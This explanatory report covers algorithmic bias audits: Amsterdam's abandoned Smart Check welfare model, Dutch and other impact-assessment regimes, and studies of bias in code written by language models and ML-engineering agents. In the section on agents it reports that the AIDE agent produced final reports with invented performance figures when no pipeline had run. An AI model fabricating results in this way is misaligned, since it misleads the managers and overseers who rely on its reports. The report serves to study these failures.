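The test on caseworkers deserves more attention because it showed that scrapping the model meant going back to a process with its own biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this made stopping "a bit like no decision". He has a point, although a biased model affects every application rather than only those one caseworker handles.

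The city had also completed the Dutch human-rights assessment (discussed below), a privacy assessment and other reviews. None of the published accounts credits any of these reviews with finding the biases that mattered, though the reviews may have led the team to run its tests.

### Should anyone have predicted this?

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, among them welfare recipients and advocates. City staff first presented the plan to them in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council advised the city to drop the plan. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. It also objected to using age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control.

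The city accepted the objections it could meet by editing the model, cutting the number of features and removing age. Changes to the model could not meet the main objection, and the city went ahead. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that everyone had been against the plan and that a discriminatory computer system was precisely what they had feared.

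Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting by nationality would not protect migrant women, and that fixing that would not protect migrant women in particular postcodes. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. He also suggested that the city could instead predict which people are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

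That suggestion concerns what the model should predict, which the technical checks did not examine. They all took "investigation-worthy" as the target and tested whether the model predicted it evenly. If the target had been "entitled but not claiming", a false positive would have led to an unnecessary letter instead of an intrusive investigation. Error rates could not have settled which model the city ought to build. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, called such matters politics or ethics, "something you cannot put into a checkbox". She and her colleagues had first heard about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to begin.

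Amsterdam's city government abolished the Participation Council in 2024 and did not connect its reasons with Smart Check in the published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The rules for a new advisory council bar former members of either council from appointment, which looks like an ordinary term limit (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). As a result, the former members who remember the argument about Smart Check will not be on the new council for the next such argument.

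### The Dutch assessment in other projects

For its human-rights assessment, Amsterdam used the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), which Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021. Its four parts cover why an organisation wants the algorithm, what data and method it uses, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights it affects. Members of parliament have called for it to be mandatory. More than 20 Dutch government organisations had adopted it as standard for high- and medium-risk algorithms, according to a presentation published by the Council of Europe (2024).

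*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots with municipalities, provinces and national bodies such as the tax administration. The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with three to 20 people in the room. Participants who had doubted the exercise were "always positively surprised" by it. They also found it slow, and often didn't know when they had answered a question well enough.

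The resulting changes are harder to identify. In some pilots the discussion raised such serious ethical problems that the organisation had to take the case back to the people responsible, even though no fundamental right was at stake. One participant said the assessment had "brought things to light that an organisation needs to take action on". Groups that ran out of time drew up a list of actions. But the evidence comes from what volunteers said afterwards, and one of the two organisations that collected it had written the assessment. We can learn from it what problems participants noticed and a little about what changed, but not whether any group was treated better. The discussions of data quality and performance often stayed abstract because there was no time to look at the algorithm itself.

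In a later evaluation, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) graded all 570 answers in ten completed assessments from five organisations. Four of the assessments were of high quality, but the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers.

| Part of the assessment | Complete answers | Incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | 54% | 27% |
| 2. What data and algorithm? | 37% | 39% |
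| 3. How will staff use it? | 57% | 18% |
| 4. Which rights does it affect? | 46% | 35% |

(The remaining answers were adequate but thin, or impossible to grade.)

The questions about bias and representative data were among the worst. People understood them in very different ways, and many wrote about data quality instead, although accurate records can still be biased. Others answered a question about quality by naming who was in charge of checking it. When asked how open they could be about the algorithm, several organisations wrote only "very open". When asked about the effect on citizens, respondents tended to describe the effect on the organisation.

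Part 1 includes the question of what problem the algorithm is supposed to solve, which Amsterdam's technical checks left out. In three of the ten assessments, the answer didn't make the problem clear. Interviewees said the question was hard because nobody had properly discussed it before, and by the time of the assessment the algorithm already existed. Six of the ten assessments also didn't explain who would be responsible once the algorithm was finished.

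Blijden and colleagues checked whether answers matched the questions, not whether they were true. The organisations had also volunteered, so a typical assessment may well be worse. Blijden and colleagues warn against judging the exercise by its paperwork alone, because every organisation said the exercise had started an ethical discussion that had hardly taken place before. Their evaluation also included six privacy assessments from the same organisations, and these were consistently well argued. Data-protection law has required such assessments in certain cases for years, and organisations employ people who know how to do them. Practice and expertise may therefore matter as much as the wording of the questions, although six documents are too few to prove it.

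### Canada, New York and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they start using an automated system, and to publish the result. The system's risk score places it on one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. At level 3 and above, for example, a person must make the final decision.

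This gives the answers consequences that the Dutch ones lack, and also gives departments a reason to answer favourably. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for its precautions gets 15% off its risk score. A raw score of 55% would drop to about 47%, moving the system from level 3 to level 2, where no human has to make the final decision. Some of the points come from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the department has a documented process for testing its data for bias, which it can answer yes to regardless of what the test found.

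New York City instead requires a measurement of bias. Since July 2023, employers there may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law doesn't require any particular result. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates.

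The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or had nothing to audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Pooled figures in a published audit can also hide bias in particular jobs, as the pymetrics study showed.

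The European Union's AI Act will require both documents and measurements. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's rights, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which removes one obstacle to testing. A draft European standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is meant to turn the general duty into instructions engineers can follow.

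Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private ones that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. They must say which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and how people can complain. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), co-written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a simple checklist "inherently dangerous".

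These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the standards weren't ready. For uses such as hiring and welfare, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports that a political agreement has since postponed the high-risk requirements.

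### Can an audit certify an unequal policy?

Ragnedda and Ruiu, who study digital inequality, want regulators to use the extra time to change what an audit covers. An institution makes a political choice when it decides what to predict. Its engineers turn that choice into a technical target, auditors test the model against the target, and the public receives the result with an auditor's authority behind it. Auditors who start after the objective is fixed can therefore certify an unequal policy without making any errors. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering" and stress that nobody has to intend it.

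Their main example, the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, supports their argument well. But they treat the result of the hospital study's simulation as a forecast, and so overstate what a better target would have done.

They propose a "power test" of four questions. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider? Who controls the data, the model and the contract? Who gets the benefits, and who bears the errors? Who can contest a decision? They argue that regulators could add these questions to existing assessments without creating a new agency. Some critics object that auditors shouldn't make policy, but they reply that an algorithm's objective is already policy, and that treating it as a technical specification only shields it from scrutiny. The AI Now Institute is more pessimistic and argues that audits, however broad, risk entrenching the industry's power and distracting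 from structural remedies.

Amsterdam is a hard case for the power test, because the city more or less applied it. The council that represented benefit recipients asked whether the model should exist, received a detailed presentation and objected in writing on principle, but it had no power to refuse. The project ended 20 months later, when a technical test gave the alderman a reason he could act on, which was evidence of bias that he couldn't defend in public. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected people to have standing to influence a system's objectives before deployment, and on this evidence that is the most important part of their proposal. The Dutch assessments suggest that if officials merely add the first question to a form, a team whose algorithm is already running will often give a vague answer.

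The case for mandatory questions is that even bad answers leave a record that others can challenge. In 2023 a reporter asked Amsterdam for its code and documents and, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, received everything immediately. Similar requests elsewhere had taken months or years. Amsterdam also had records to hand over. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. If testing had been mandatory, these omissions would at least have broken the rules.

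But a record helps outsiders only if they can see it. The Dutch interior ministry invited dozens of organisations to share their completed assessments with Blijden and colleagues. Five did, on condition of anonymity, and the ministry never saw the documents. A public record can also be out of date. Amsterdam's register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still says the model treats different groups "more equally" than the existing process and does not mention what happened in the pilot.

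## Do the questions work when an AI system writes the code?

Language models now write much of the code in machine-learning projects. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a GitHub figure that more than 92% of developers use AI coding tools. If an analyst at the call-centre company asks a language model to "predict good ratings from these columns", it may pick the features, clean the data, choose the objective and write the test. The analyst's checklist then covers decisions she didn't make. The company can put the questions to the language model instead, or have a second language model review the result.

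### How often the code uses a protected attribute

In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini to write short programs that judge whether someone is a good credit risk, earns more than $50,000 or will reoffend. They ran each program on a public dataset, changed one attribute, such as sex, for everybody, and ran it again. If the decision changed for more than 10% of people, they counted the program as biased. The code bias score is the share of programs counted as biased, so 0.78 means 78 out of 100. They acknowledge that no theory supports a particular threshold.

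The table gives GPT-4o's scores for three of the four prompts they compared.

| Task and attribute | "Choose the attributes you need" | "Say what you need, then see the list" | Told which attribute is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: sex | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Income: age | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Income: sex | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Income: race | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Income: marital status | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0 |
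| Reoffending: age | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Reoffending: sex | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Reoffending: race | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0 |

The fourth prompt told GPT-4o to use every attribute, which raised the score for sex in the credit programs to 0.62. The second column shows that a challenge question can reduce one bias while increasing another. Asking the model to work out what it needed before it saw the data reduced bias by sex, but far more of the reoffending programs then relied on race.

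These programs apply fixed rules, whereas most of the systems in earlier sections learn from data. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models, including GPT-5 Mini, to write both kinds of program for seven tasks such as credit scoring. On average, a given protected attribute appeared in about 59% of the fixed-rule programs and 88% of the machine-learning pipelines, which prepare data and train a model on it. The language models were selective about which columns they kept. For example, Llama 3.3 70B kept 89% of the protected attributes but only 11% of deliberately useless attributes, such as a person's favourite colour.

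A pipeline that uses race isn't necessarily biased, because using a protected attribute can make predictions fairer, as in the earlier example of the unfamiliar keyboard. The researchers didn't test for bias by training the models, but every pipeline in a sample they checked by hand used the attributes as ordinary features, with no step to correct for bias. The 88% figure therefore shows how often a language model makes a choice that someone should question.

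When Bui and colleagues asked the models whether finished code used a protected attribute, the models did about as well with pipelines as with fixed rules. Like the engineers in Boyd's study, they could often identify a problem when asked about it, even if they hadn't avoided it while working. A general instruction to avoid biased code had little effect, however. Forbidding protected attributes and asking for step-by-step reasoning worked best, but the pipelines still used those attributes more often than the fixed rules did.

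### A perfect score that can hide bias

In Chen and colleagues' study, naming the protected attribute reduced every score to zero. They still conclude that restricting attributes is not, on its own, a balanced or effective remedy. One reason to agree is that the score has the same weakness as submitting each job application under two names. A program that never reads a person's sex passes both tests automatically, even if other features stand in for sex.

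The income data, for example, has a "relationship" column with entries such as "husband" and "wife". Suppose a program predicts a high income for every husband and nobody else, and 600 out of 1,000 men are husbands. It then predicts a high income for 60% of the men and none of the women. The test changes a husband's recorded sex to female but leaves "husband" in the relationship column, so the prediction stays the same and the program passes.

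A reviewer could catch this by comparing selection rates and error rates for men and women, since the data include each person's sex and actual income.

### Fairness prompts can backfire

In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave four older language models 343 programming tasks, such as deciding who is suitable for a job or a benefit. They counted a program as biased if changing only a protected attribute changed its answer. In a second version of the prompt, they added a sentence asking the model to think step by step and "ensure fairness". A third version also told the model that it was a fair and impartial developer.

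| Biased programs | No fairness prompt | "Ensure fairness" | "Ensure fairness" and a fair persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| Codechat-bison | 40.1% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3% | 25.7% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 36.7% | 48.8% |

Rabbi and colleagues suggest that reasoning aloud brings out stereotypes the model has already learned, though they didn't test that explanation. Other models have responded differently. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, studied nine fairly small open models and found that reasoning before writing code reduced the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%, using prompts that didn't mention fairness. The code's average score on an automatic checker for errors and style also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59. The models sometimes wrote biased code even after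 unbiased reasoning.

Chen and colleagues found that the result also depends on the attribute. When they asked GPT-4o to reason about which attributes it needed, the income score for sex fell from 0.78 to 0.05, but the score for age fell only from 0.99 to 0.89. Adding three worked examples, with reasons for leaving age out or giving it no real influence, brought the score for age down to 0.06. A prompt may need to explain why age should not influence the result, even in a task where the model would already tend to avoid using sex.

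A company therefore has to measure a prompt's effect with its own model and task, even if the prompt worked for someone else.

### Agents that build the whole pipeline

Some AI agents take raw data and a request in plain English, then write, run and revise a pipeline until its predictions stop improving or they run out of time. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested two of these agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero. AIDE ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and MLZero on GPT-4.1.

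The agents had to build a model that detects skin cancer in photographs. They had more than 17,000 training images labelled by skin tone, and the researchers tested the resulting models on 656 images from another collection. Each agent attempted each of the four versions of the request seven times.

| What the request said about fairness | AIDE pipelines that tried to reduce the gap between skin tones |
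|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 7 |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | 0 of 7 |
| Keep the performance gap between light and dark skin small | 3 of 7 |
| The same, with suggested methods | 7 of 7 |

AIDE's pipelines never read the skin-tone column when the request was vague. More specific requests changed the code but did not make the models fairer. AIDE often gave extra weight to images from the less common skin tones, but its models often did little better than chance at telling malignant from benign images of the darkest skin. MLZero acted on skin tone in only two of seven attempts, even with suggested methods, and its models had the same difficulty with the darkest skin.

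A pipeline written by experts was much fairer than anything the agents produced. It removed duplicate and poor-quality images from the same training collection, and selected among versions of its model based on both overall performance and the gap between skin tones. The study covers one medical task and 28 attempts per agent, so it can't show how agents do on other tasks. But it measured finished models on real cases, which the studies of generated code above did not.

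Richter and colleagues also found a bug in AIDE that stopped many of its programs from running. In some attempts, no pipeline ran successfully, but AIDE still wrote a final report with invented performance figures. The researchers repaired the software so that the pipelines ran. Before the repair, a manager who asked AIDE for the error rate in each group could have received precise but invented figures.

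### A second model as reviewer

A company could give the fairness questions to a separate reviewer, as it might with a human team. Rabbi and colleagues first tried a group of GPT-3.5 agents with roles such as architect, developer and tester. Telling every agent to be fair produced more bias than telling none. The researchers suspect that each agent relied on the others to handle fairness.

The researchers then added agents whose only job was fairness. Before anyone writes code, one of these agents reads the task description and identifies the attributes the task requires. The code must not use any others. After another agent has written the code, a reviewer lists any violations and a separate agent rewrites the program, for up to three rounds. This reduced the share of biased programs by 65.1% compared with a single developer agent.

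The correctness score also rose, from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it includes credit for leaving out protected attributes, so part of the rise is the same improvement counted twice.

The reviewer depends heavily on the task description. At the clinic that double-books patients, the description would ask for a prediction based on past absences, so the reviewer would approve past absences as a feature even though they reflect the unreliable bus.

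In Chen and colleagues' system, a second agent reviewed each program using the share of people whose result changed when the protected attribute changed, and a third revised the program up to five times. The income score for sex fell from 0.78 to 0.04, and the score for age from 0.99 to 0.47. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. The measurement helps the reviewer, but the researchers also used it to grade the final programs, so both the review and the grading could miss features that stand in for sex.

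Sun and colleagues' method acts earlier, checking the model's written reasoning for bias and rewriting that reasoning before the model produces any code. This cut their measure of code bias by 84% on average and largely preserved code quality. Like the other two reviewers, the method acts on explicit uses of protected attributes. None of these studies checked error rates among real people.

### Prompts against cognitive bias

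Researchers have also tested whether prompts protect language models from cognitive bias, such as following the crowd. Such bias is a different outcome from unfair treatment of groups.

*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of software dilemmas with the same logic and the same correct answer. One version in each pair adds a misleading hint, for example that a shortcut worked well on an earlier project. If the model's answer changes, the hint has influenced it. The answer changed in 5.9% of pairs for anchoring and 35.3% for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

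A follow-up by Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, compared prompts across six low-cost models and eight cognitive biases.

| Prompt | Typical share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Don't let cognitive bias influence you | 10.3% |
| State the relevant engineering principles and use them to justify the answer | 7.2% |
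| State the principles, with the warning | 6.3% |

A principle might be that security matters more than speed. The last prompt roughly halved the models' sensitivity overall and cut it by as much as 73% for some biases. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect on any single bias.

Unlike the other biases, hindsight bias got worse when the models wrote their own principles. The researchers think a model that already knows the outcome picks principles to justify it. Principles taken from the benchmark's own formal logic worked best against this bias. A team that wants a model to judge the team's past design decisions might therefore do better to supply the principles and not tell the model how the project turned out.

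The gains may be smaller in ordinary use. On the most complex dilemmas, the share of changed answers fell from 17.0% to 12.2%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The researchers also searched real conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found clear examples of such hints in only 97 of 5,269 coding prompts, though their method would have missed some.

A general question can sometimes work better than a specific one. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose the better of two answers or the correct answer to a chemistry question. The models were first given a false claim that most people preferred a wrong answer. A general prompt told the models to reflect on whether they were biased, a targeted prompt warned them about popular opinion and three other influences, and a third method gave them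 worked examples.

| Average accuracy after the false claim | Choosing the better answer | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| No extra prompt | 47% | 50% |
| General reflection | 57% | 58% |
| Targeted prompt | 66% | 48% |
| Worked examples | 74% | 54% |

The effects varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In chemistry, the worked examples raised Llama 3.3's accuracy from 43% to 81% but lowered GPT-4o's from 43% to 30%. General reflection helped more consistently on the factual questions, and a team can use it without knowing in advance which influence to expect. But the targeted prompt and the examples did better on questions of preference, which are closer to many design decisions.

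### Developers who accept the model's answer

A person usually decides whether to use the code. Zhou and colleagues watched 14 students and professionals work on their own projects with AI assistants for an hour each. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or writing a prompt, and looked for signs of cognitive bias in each one. They found signs in 48.8% of all actions and in 456 of the 808 that involved the assistant (56.4%). Their counts imply a rate of about 44% for the remaining actions. (The paper's abstract describes 56.4% as the assistant's share of all biased actions, but the counts put that share at 46%.)

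The most common pattern was taking a quick solution even though it would probably cause problems later. The second most common was trusting a suggestion because it came from an AI system. One developer who didn't want to deal with web-page code asked ChatGPT for a complete program and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until he got a version that ran without errors.

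This developer at least knew from an error message that something was wrong. A hiring model can underrate women without producing an error message, so someone who stops checking when the errors disappear won't find the bias.

The study doesn't show that AI assistants caused the difference. Developers chose when to use them, and may have done so for harder or less familiar work. The researchers' categories were also broad, and included treating the assistant like a person, for example by saying "Thank you". Developers later undid or redid 29.8% of the biased actions that involved an assistant and 29.5% of all actions that involved one, so cognitive bias, as the researchers defined it, was a poor guide to whether the work would need redoing.

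### Cheap answers and shared blind spots

The main attraction of putting challenge questions to a language model is that it can answer all of them every time for very little money. Sovrano and colleagues estimate that the roughly 2.1 million requests in their 2026 experiments would cost $540 at GPT-4.1 mini's prices, or about a fortieth of a cent each. At that rate, answering all 245 questions in the Australian question bank would cost about six cents. A real review would cost more, because the model would have to read the project's code and documents, but probably far less than a meeting. A model also won't skip the fairness section because a deadline is close, as a data scientist might.

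An AI system may answer the questions fluently even when nobody has measured anything. AIDE's invented figures are the clearest example of this risk, and a second model may not catch them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, inserting a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made DeepSeek's reasoning model more likely to choose the second one, although the phrase added no information. A model reviewing a bias report might likewise rate it highly just because it sounds thoughtful. A company can reduce the risk by accepting a number only if it comes with the code and data that produced it, and by having software rerun the calculation.

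A language model's mistakes can also repeat across projects. Suppose 100 clinics each have a problem like the unreliable bus, and a human reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing it. If each clinic has its own reviewer, about 70 clinics will learn of the problem. If all 100 use the same language model and it consistently overlooks transport, none will, and asking the model again won't help much.

Using models from different companies helps only where their weaknesses differ. When GPT-4o and Gemini could choose their own attributes in Chen and colleagues' income task, both scored 0.93 for marital status and zero for race, so neither seems a good choice for checking the other's use of marital status. The four models in Rabbi and colleagues' study differed more. When their programs favoured a racial group, GPT-3.5's tended to favour Black people, codechat-bison's white people, CodeLlama's Asian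 people, and Claude 3 Haiku's Hispanic and Asian people. Comparing the programs could have revealed these biases.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may follow fairness instructions much better. Sovrano and colleagues estimated that repeating their experiments on a leading model would have cost between $3,000 and $8,000, a small sum for a company that plans to rely on such a model. Even a more capable model would need information that the records leave out, such as why the clinic's patients missed their appointments.
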